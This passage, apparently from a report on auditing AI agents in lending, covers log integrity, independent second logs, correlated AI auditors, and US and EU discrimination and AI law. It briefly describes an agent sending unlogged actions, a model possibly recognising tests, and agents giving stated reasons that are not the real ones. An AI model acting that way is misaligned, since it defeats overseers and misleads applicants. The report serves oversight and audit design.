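| The agent's log shows that someone clicked "confirm" in its chat window, but the server's complete log has no approval | The claim is false |
| No surviving log mentions an approval, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for that email |
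| The agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four | Undecidable for the fourth until she learns who sent it |

Suppose an auditor is checking the claim that an AI agent sent no unapproved emails in March. One proven exception refutes the claim, but to support it she must also rule out emails that nobody logged. Zhao and colleagues prove that she can't do this from the agent's log alone. The log could be identical whether the agent sent no unapproved emails or sent one and left it out. Since she would reach the same verdict in both cases, either "true" or "false" would be wrong in one of them, and she can only answer "undecidable".

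Better protection for the agent's log would not solve this. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: none, a log that only allows additions, a hash chain, and digital signatures. In a hash chain, each entry contains a digest of the one before, so changing an entry later breaks the chain, but the chain can't show whether the entry was true when it was written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a harness leave the model's reply out of its log in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in another 14, and the hash chain verified all 28 logs.

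They also examined sixteen software frameworks for running agents and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the log. Such a log can mislead even when nobody is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, rejected some of the model's replies, for example when a reply contained several tool calls, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model, although the logs looked complete.

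Reading logs more carefully doesn't help much either. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with them. The best of three language models flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals, while panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%. The same readers were good at working out what fault an agent had been trying to fix, so a log can be very useful for understanding a run even if it is poor proof of what happened.

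A second log, written by something the harness doesn't control, was far more effective. Dai and colleagues recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, along with the programs the harness ran and the files it changed. They then compared the two logs. Entries that appeared only in the second log were omissions, and entries that appeared only in the harness's log were inventions or alterations. With the rules fixed in advance, this comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The program records were necessary when a harness reported failed software tests as passed, both to the model and in its log. The recorded conversation then contained the same false results, but the programs' exit codes revealed the failures in all 11 such runs.

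These experiments used programming agents on tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to loans. The principle of checking the agent's log against a record from another source should still apply, and the lender may already have suitable sources. The credit agency knows which reports the agent requested, and the company that supplies the language model may keep its own copy of each call. In one set of experiments, the supplier's copies of all 708 calls matched the second log exactly. Outside copies also protect against a lender that controls both logs and rewrites them to agree.

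### When the auditor runs on the same model

Lenders increasingly have the option of using one AI agent to audit another. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that such an audit can lack independence even if a separate team runs it. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What technology it shares with the agent | What the evidence can withstand |
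|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Same model and tools | Nothing: it is the agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team with the same managers | A different version of the model, but some shared tools | Changes by the agent |
| 2 | An outside firm that the company pays | A different model family, supplier and tools | Later changes by the operator or supplier |
| 3 | A body that someone else appoints and pays | No shared AI components | Records that the supplier fabricated from the start |

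The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If the lender's internal audit team uses an agent built on the same model, and that agent reads ordinary logs, the grades are 1, 0 and 1, so the overall grade is 0.

Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the danger with a calculation. They assume that the agent and the auditor each miss 10% of faults, and that nine-tenths of those misses have a shared cause that defeats both. The shared cause therefore accounts for 9% of faults. Each misses about 1.1% of the remaining 91% independently, so the chance that both miss a fault is

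0.09 + 0.91 × 0.011² ≈ 0.0901

The agent misses 10% of faults, and the auditor catches 9.9% of those. If the internal team reports only 60% of what the auditor catches, the audit reveals 0.6 × 9.9%, or 5.9%, of the faults the agent misses. This figure is calculated from assumed values, not measured in a real audit, and it ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when those values vary within limits that Ghanem and Al-Bander consider.

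Adding more auditors built on similar models helps less than one might expect. If n auditors' mistakes have a correlation of ρ, together they provide as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine model judges from seven families that was worth about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. A simple program or a person who recalculates the applicant's debts from her bank statements shares no AI components with the agent, and may therefore add more than several further models would.

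Taking the lowest grade is an easy rule to understand, but it can rank audits badly. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's own model, an internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 detects 51.6% of the hardest type of fault, while an outside firm with grades of 2, 2 and 2 detects 45.8%, yet the rule ranks the outside firm higher. An auditor should therefore report all three grades. The grades also don't measure how much the evidence covers. If the agent's software cuts off a bank statement after ten pages, even a perfectly signed record of those pages covers only part of the statement.

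### Privacy, storage and the cost of reading

A full trace of a loan application contains payslips, bank statements and perhaps an explanation of why the applicant stopped work. Logging the trace creates another copy of this information that staff could misuse or thieves could steal. Zhao and colleagues recommend that a second log keep only the fields that the auditor's decision rule needs. The lender's mail system could store the recipient of each letter and a cryptographic hash of its text instead of the letter itself. If someone later produces the letter, the auditor can confirm that the system sent it. But if nobody kept the letter, she can't check whether it was accurate. Sparse logs are therefore better for checking an agent's actions than the content of its messages.

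*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a way to delete personal data without breaking a hash chain. The system encrypts the contents of each action and calculates the chain from digests of them. After a set period, it erases the encrypted contents but keeps the digests and the decisions, so an auditor can still verify the chain. After that, the auditor can confirm that the agent made a decision but not that it described the credit report correctly. The lender should therefore keep the contents at least as long as applicants can dispute a refusal.

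Storage and speed are smaller obstacles. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the second log needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the logs it was used to check. Their version took up 2.78 times as much space, though, because it saved a new copy each time some harnesses rewrote their files. Nian and colleagues report that checking each tool call against policy and signing a record of it typically added 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model takes seconds to respond.

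Having a model read the traces is also cheap. AgentPex used about 78,000 tokens (chunks of text) per trace, which cost roughly 1.9 US cents, so a lender with 100,000 applications a year would pay about $1,900 if its traces were similarly long. Longer traces and more rules would raise the cost. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) used one set of traces with a median length of 27,800 tokens, and a model that reread a trace of that length for each of 50 rules would process 1.4 million tokens. The paper instead proposes condensing each trace once into a ledger that a model can check against many rules.

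People's time is the scarcer resource. If the lender's agent broke some rule as often as Claude did in its successful traces, 83,000 of the 100,000 files would contain a violation, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take employees about 6,900 hours. Sharma and colleagues warn that staff who receive too many trivial alerts will start to ignore the serious ones. The lender could instead have people review every suspected serious breach, such as a missing identity check, and a random sample of everything else, including files where the software found nothing.

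## What the law requires for decisions about individuals

When an applicant believes she was refused a loan because of her address or ethnicity, the relevant evidence depends on which law she relies on. Under some laws, the case depends on outcomes, such as how often the lender approves applicants from each ethnic group. Under others, it depends on what caused the individual refusal or on the procedure the lender followed. Few of these laws require an audit, but they determine how useful an auditor's findings are in a dispute.

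### Discrimination by effect and by motive

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and the plaintiff must show a discriminatory motive. Disparate impact means using a seemingly neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than others without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended that effect. The Supreme Court first accepted a disparate-impact claim in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). The employer had required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well.

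A gap in outcomes can start a disparate-impact case but can't win it. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery could not make their case with racial statistics alone. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, a claim now has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out. Suppose an employer's model gives candidates points for living near the office:

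| What has to be shown | By whom | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The points for distance cause a gap between groups | The candidate | Hiring rates by group, and the same applications with the distances randomised |
| The points are job-related and consistent with business necessity | The employer | Records of whether staff who live nearby stay longer or work better |
| The employer refuses an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap | The candidate | A version of the model retrained without distance |

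A claim about effects therefore needs causal evidence too, and the candidate can't retrain the model without the employer's data. This is one reason Kleinberg and colleagues want firms to keep their training data.

In a disparate-treatment case, an auditor can change the recorded race, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decision changes. Title VII forbids worse treatment "because of" race, which courts have read to require a but-for cause. If a candidate's race and her qualifications were each enough to reject her, changing her race alone would not reverse the decision, as in the two-rule loan. In 1991, Congress addressed this problem for employment by allowing claims when race was a motivating factor, even if other factors contributed.

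Test files can show that a model responds to race, but not that anyone intended this. A language model may infer ethnicity from names without the lender's knowledge, and it is unclear whether the lender would then have a discriminatory motive. An auditor looking for a motive needs emails, minutes and the instructions staff gave the agent. If these show that the lender chose postcodes to exclude an ethnic group, the lender's rule is disparate treatment even though it never mentions ethnicity.

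### Federal policy on disparate impact in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to eliminate its use as far as possible, and in December the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The main change for lenders came on 22 April 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes most consumer credit rules, published *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. Under this final rule, effective 90 days after publication, the Act does not permit disparate-impact claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave up such claims on 7 August, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*.

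The CFPB argues that the wording of the employment and housing laws refers to the effects of what employers and landlords do, whereas the credit law only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The previous regulation relied on congressional reports from the 1970s, one of which said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a creditor's practices. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, and many commenters argued that the spread of AI made disparate-impact claims more necessary.

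Title VII's text mentions disparate impact, so the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel narrowed the claim instead. Under its opinion of 9 June 2026, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, while a rejected candidate would have to show from the start of the case that the practice itself caused the disparity between groups. This would be hard for someone rejected by an AI system, because she would usually have to allege a specific cause before the court ordered the employer to disclose anything about its model.

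Zheliabovskii (2026) points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the opinion did not change Title VII or end private lawsuits. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is also preparing to withdraw its 1978 guidelines on selecting employees, the source of the four-fifths warning level. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Ogletree Deakins reported that the target for final action was November 2026 and that no final rule had been issued at the time of writing.

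Disparate-impact claims remain available for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and for other loans under some state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). Two lawsuits also challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed the second on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). American lenders therefore still have reason to measure their outcomes, although action by a federal agency is less of a concern.

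Opponents of disparate impact argue that it pushes companies to make decisions based on race. An Office of Legal Counsel opinion cites the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. This is a real risk, but the opinion treats even a race-neutral change as discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer whose audit reveals a racial gap could then face a discrimination claim whether or not it switches to a model with a smaller gap.

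The FTC also objects to the statistics. Federal rules generally prevent lenders from asking applicants about race except for mortgages, so auditors often estimate it from surnames and addresses. In the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, the agency calls this method "dodgy" and cites criticism of its high error rates for minorities. Such errors can hide a gap as well as create one. Suppose a lender approves 40% of one group and 30% of another, an impact ratio of 0.75. If the groups are equal in size and the auditor assigns a random fifth of each to the other, the measured rates will be

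0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 30% = 38%

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 40% = 32%

The ratio is now 0.84, which is above the warning level. Errors related to income or neighbourhood could raise or lower it. The FTC's criticism is therefore a good reason to measure error rates, but not to assume the gaps are imaginary.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is unusual in requiring an independent audit. An employer that uses an automated tool in hiring or promotion must have it audited every year, publish the results and notify candidates, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

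The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool selects candidates, she compares the share of each group it selects. If it scores them, she compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. The median may be far from the score that a candidate needs to get an interview. Suppose the tool scores 1,000 candidates and the employer interviews the top 100:

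| | Group A (500 candidates) | Group B (500 candidates) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 260 (52%) | 240 (48%) | 0.92 |
| In the top 100 | 70 (14%) | 30 (6%) | 0.43 |

The employer can publish the ratio of 0.92 although members of group A are more than twice as likely to get an interview.

The audit measures only outcomes. The auditor doesn't have to find out which inputs produce a gap, check whether the scores predict good work, or examine age or disability. She may leave out a racial group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

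Few employers seem to publish anything. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. An employer that has posted nothing may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole criterion, counts for more than any other criterion, or can overrule a human conclusion. Employers make that judgement themselves, and one with a low ratio has an incentive to decide that its tool isn't covered, since publishing the ratio would give rejected candidates evidence for a lawsuit.

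Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for a study published the same year. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective audit regime, partly because its definitions were unclear and partly because auditors struggled to get data from employers and suppliers.

The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the compliance reviews and the handling of complaints. The department had particular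 trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to a comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Complaints can't make up for this, because candidates who don't know that a tool screened them have no reason to complain.

These findings show that the law is easy to avoid, but they don't show how biased the tools are. The employers that publish audits may well be those with the best ratios, so even a complete collection of posted audits would be a poor guide to the tools other employers use.

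### Specific reasons for refusing credit

American lenders must also explain individual refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she fell short of its internal standards or didn't reach the required score.

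The official commentary on the regulation says the lender's reasons must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would find it puzzling. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" without saying that she had moved too recently.

For scoring models, the commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. It can also use another method that gives similar results. Say the pass mark is 600 and the applicant scores 560:

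| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 120 | 145 | 140 |
| Existing debts | 140 | 145 | 170 |
| Years in current job | 150 | 150 | 145 |
| Postcode | 150 | 165 | 160 |
| Total | 560 | 605 | 615 |

The applicant lost 25 points on income and 15 on postcode compared with people who just passed, but 30 on debts and 20 on income compared with all applicants. If the lender gives two reasons, she learns about her postcode only under the first comparison. An auditor should check which comparison the lender used, as with the Shapley values, and ask how it decided how many reasons to give.

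The notice is evidence of what caused one decision. A lender that automatically refuses people below a certain income must name that rule in the notice. But if the program refuses an applicant on income before it checks their postcode, an accurate notice will leave out the postcode rule, as the log did in the two-rule loan example.

An AI agent makes the duty to give accurate reasons harder to meet, because its stated reasons may not be the real ones, as Arcuschin and colleagues found with loan decisions. The lender should therefore test those reasons with altered files before putting them in a notice. The CFPB said in 2022 guidance that lenders can't use a model's complexity as an excuse for failing to give accurate reasons. An agency can withdraw guidance more easily than a regulation, but the duty itself comes from the act and Regulation B.

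Under the CFPB's 2026 rule, an applicant can still demand the reasons for her own refusal, but the federal regulation no longer lets her challenge a neutral factor because of its effect on her ethnic group (disparate impact). The bureau's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002* lists this change alongside changes to the treatment of statements that discourage people from applying and of special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

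### The procedure "actually applied" in the European Union

European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet to refuse a customer a €10-a-month contract, and the customer wanted to know how the assessment worked (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

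The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to produce the result (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). She had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used and how, so that she could challenge the decision. A general brochure about credit scoring would not be enough, nor would a plausible explanation written afterwards that didn't match what the system had done.

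The company also could not meet its obligation just by handing over an algorithm or a complex formula, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. In the earlier loan example, the lender could say that it would have approved the applicant if she had earned £28,000 instead of £24,000.

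That statement comes from varying inputs and observing outputs, so the Court was willing to accept input-output evidence as part of an explanation of a process. This makes sense for an applicant who wants to challenge a refusal. But if the lender told her only about her income, and not that a typical postcode would also have got her the loan, the explanation would probably fall short of the Court's standard. An auditor can check the lender's account against logs of the data it used.

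The ruling also allows an auditor or judge to see more than the applicant does. If a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure. Austrian law generally denied access when disclosure would reveal business secrets, and the Court found such a blanket rule incompatible with EU law.

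This right covers solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender can't necessarily avoid it by having an employee sign the refusal. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. An auditor may therefore need to find out how often loan officers depart from the score.

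### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation, even when an employee makes the final decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including credit-scoring systems. The decision must significantly affect the person, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then require a clear explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

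Article 86 gives people a right to fairly high-level evidence about the decision process. A lender might have to explain that its model produced a score, that the score fell below the cut-off, and that a loan officer reviewed the file and upheld the refusal. Article 86 doesn't require the lender to show approval rates by group or disclose the model's internal computation. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so an applicant refused by a fully automated system would normally rely on the data protection rules.

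It is unclear when the right under Article 86 takes effect. The act originally set the date at 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU bodies agreed to delay parts of the act (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026), and the main requirements on high-risk systems such as credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027. The delay covers the chapter containing those requirements, but Article 86 is in a later chapter on enforcement. On a literal reading, applicants have had the right since August 2026. A lender could argue that the right depends on a system being high-risk, and that the rules for classifying systems are in the delayed chapter. Until someone with authority settles the question, lenders would be safer preparing to answer requests now.

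### Colorado and California from January 2027

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. Elon Musk's xAI challenged it in court, and a federal magistrate judge suspended its enforcement, according to LawFuel. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The replacement drops many of the original procedural duties, including impact assessments, and focuses on what companies must tell people about decisions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

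California's rules on automated decisions under its consumer privacy law start to apply the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the two:

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions are covered | Those that an automated output materially influences | Those made without meaningful human involvement |
| Before the decision | Notice that the company uses the technology | Notice of how it works, which kinds of data affect the output, and the right to opt out |
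| After the decision | After an adverse outcome, a plain description of the decision and the technology's role, and a way to correct inaccurate data | On request, how the system processed the person's data, what it produced and how the company used that output |

Whether a law covers a lender can depend on evidence about the lender's process. In California, human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. A policy that calls for human review is weak evidence that reviewers meet these conditions. An auditor would want to know what training loan officers have had, how long they spend on a file and how often they overrule the score.

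Under Colorado's test, an output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The lender could check this by hiding the score from loan officers for a random sample of files and comparing their decisions with those on similar files where they saw it. If the approval rates matched, that would suggest the score had little influence on average, though it could still have changed some denials to approvals and some approvals to denials.

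California's rules give people either a right to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. One exception covers tools that only assess ability for admissions or hiring, if they work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate, so a company that relies on it needs evidence about outcomes. The rules cover lending, but they will have a limited effect on many lenders because California's privacy law exempts much of the personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers.

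Colorado was still finishing its regulations in the autumn, publishing a draft on 6 October and holding a hearing on 26 October. The attorney general promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise was not binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of companies' obligations. Crenshaw also argued that the draft's presumption about when a tool materially influences a decision was broader than the statute.

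Separate civil rights rules for automated hiring systems have applied to California employers since October 2025. They don't require an audit, but they make an employer's bias testing relevant evidence in a discrimination case. That evidence includes how recent and thorough the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded. Employers must also keep data from these systems for four years, which gives a rejected candidate's expert a better chance of reconstructing the decision.

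## What regulators can inspect in AI systems and their developers

Some regulators, and auditors appointed under certain laws, can inspect a lender's training data and interview its staff, while a refused applicant can only ask the lender for reasons. European law on high-risk AI starts with documents about the system and allows access to the model's parameters only as a last resort. The Illinois legislature has instead chosen to have auditors examine the procedures of companies that develop the most powerful models, without requiring anyone to test a model.

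### The order of evidence under the EU AI Act

Before a high-risk AI system goes on the EU market, someone has to assess whether it meets the AI Act's requirements. For some systems this must be a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for such work. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the part of the act that governs these assessments, the body works through the evidence in a set order:

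| Evidence | When the body can get it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Always |
| Training, validation and testing data | Where relevant, and only as far as the body's tasks require |
| Further evidence or tests from the provider | When the body asks for them |
| The body's own tests | When the provider's tests don't satisfy it |
| The trained model and its parameters | On a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient |

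The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Its technical documentation describes how it designed, trained and tested the system. The body also assesses the provider's quality management and can visit the premises where the provider does this work. It returns for periodic audits, when it may run more tests. The provider must report planned changes that could affect compliance, so a retrained model may need a new assessment. If the training data doesn't meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

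The assessor begins with what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access and gets white-box access last. For a scoring model, this order probably weakens the audit little. An assessor who has the training data can train her own version of the model and compare the two, as Kleinberg and colleagues propose. She can also run as many test applications as she needs. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, most tools for looking inside a model added little to what ten examples of its decisions showed.

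Requiring tests before access to parameters is harder to defend for systems built on language models. An assessor whose tests found nothing wrong has little basis for a reasoned request for the parameters, even though a model that recognised the tests could have produced the same results. She might have to rely on general evidence that models can recognise tests, and the provider could reply that nobody has shown this about its own system. Annex VII does not specify how much proof she needs.

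The act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). Providers and the companies that use their systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The act lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. For other systems, it specifies only the logs' purposes, such as detecting risks and monitoring how the system works. A lender's logs could therefore lack information an auditor needs, such as a record of employees' approvals.

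### Systems that providers assess themselves

For most of the uses the act lists as high-risk, providers assess their own compliance without a notified body. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* reproduces the rule, which applies to points 2 to 8 of the act's list, including education, employment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the procedure, in which the provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation. A lender that built its own scoring model could therefore declare that the model complied without any outsider having examined it.

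Point 1 of the list covers biometric systems. Their providers can choose internal control if they have fully applied harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission asked for these standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026. The standards bodies published the first standard in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. It covers quality management, so providers have an agreed way to organise their work but not yet one to measure properties such as accuracy.

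The delay is one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reports. These dates now apply:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest of the act, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring |
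| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Once the rules apply, a national authority, normally the financial supervisor if the lender is a bank, can check the lender's self-assessment. The authority can demand the documentation and the data sets, but it can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted other tests and checks (Article 74). Regulators therefore get evidence in much the same order as notified bodies, but they act after the system has begun making decisions about people, and only if they choose to investigate.

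The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, justifies regulation partly by noting that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision. For credit scoring, the act addresses this mainly by requiring the provider to document its work. The documentation helps later investigators, but it doesn't ensure that anyone independent has checked the work.

### The AI Office and general-purpose models

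The lender's AI agent runs on another company's language model, which falls under separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules, and its full powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from the model's developer. If these aren't enough to assess compliance, the Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, through an interface or other technical means, and it can ask for source code. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

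For the most capable models, which the act says may pose "systemic risk", the Office can also evaluate the model to investigate that risk, without first showing that documents were insufficient. This power is better suited to models that might behave well in tests, because the Office can look for a fault without already having evidence of one.

The July amendment expanded the Office's enforcement role further, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But responsibility for an agent like the lender's could still be split between the AI Office, which can examine the language model, and the financial supervisor, which can examine how the lender uses it. If the agent mixed up two applicants because of how the lender's software passed documents to the model, an evaluation of the model alone would miss the fault.

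Developers of general-purpose models have no harmonised standards to follow, and the European Parliament reports that the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. The Commission points developers to a voluntary code of practice. Under one of the code's commitments, a developer must make someone responsible for assessing whether its management of systemic risk is adequate, and report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The developer's own staff can do this job.

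### Yearly audits of online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for yearly independent audits. The auditors check whether the companies comply with duties such as assessing the risks from their recommendation algorithms. The companies must give the auditors access to relevant data and premises and answer their questions. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative, and a company must respond to the auditor's recommendations if the opinion is not fully positive.

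Before the law was passed, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021) that platforms could capture the auditors they choose and pay. The law includes some protection for auditors' independence. For example, an auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous year, and its fee can't depend on the result.

Daphne Keller, a lawyer who studies platform regulation at Stanford University, argues in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024) that because auditors need things they can count and compare, the law encourages platforms to adopt standardised processes that produce tidy records, whether or not this leads to better decisions about what people may say. For instance, an auditor can easily verify that a platform answered 95% of complaints within a day. To check whether the answers were right, she would have to judge a sample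 of the complaints again. The law gives her enough access to do this, but a finding that the platform misjudged whether a post was hateful is harder to defend in an audit report than a finding that it missed a deadline.

### Annual audits in Illinois from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets up annual audits for "large frontier developers". These are companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The act covers catastrophic risk, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It would not cover a model that was biased against loan applicants.

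Each developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it decides whether to release a model. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, it must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings.

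The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for this work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can make her read sensitive material on its premises and restrict note-taking or copying. Her report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
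- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have been given responsibility and the power to exercise it
- the method she used and the kind of information she reviewed.

This is an audit of the developer's procedures, and the act does not require the auditor to query the model. Suppose a framework requires the developer to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and a safety committee to review the results before release. The auditor can check that the tests took place and that the committee saw the results before approving the release. She could confirm all of this without learning that the tests were too easy to reveal what the model could do.

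The auditor may be able to go further and test the model, since the act doesn't forbid it. She could argue that she needs the model, or at least the full test results, to judge whether the internal controls work. The developer could reply that the act only requires her to check whether it did what it promised in its framework. The act leaves the auditor and the developer, who is paying for the audit, to settle this disagreement themselves.

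The developer also writes the framework, on topics the act specifies, and can set thresholds that are easy to meet. "Substantially complied" also leaves room for judgement. A company that followed its release procedure for eleven models and skipped it for the twelfth complied 92% of the time, but the twelfth could have been the most dangerous. The duty to describe material deviations should reveal such a case, provided the auditor considers it material.

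Within 30 days of getting the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and security information, among other things, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can. A developer that doesn't arrange an audit or follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue.

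A developer can comply with designated federal rules instead of the Illinois act, but only if those rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the act's. A federal law that required only incident reports would not qualify.

California legislators have also considered who should be allowed to audit AI systems, in two bills introduced in 2025. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of auditors' misconduct. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI systems, and that certified developers get a defence against some injury claims. A register would help to expose bad auditors but wouldn't determine what evidence they collect. A legal defence would make the quality of that evidence more important, since an injured person could lose her case because a certifier had accepted weak evidence.

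### How an auditor tests a control

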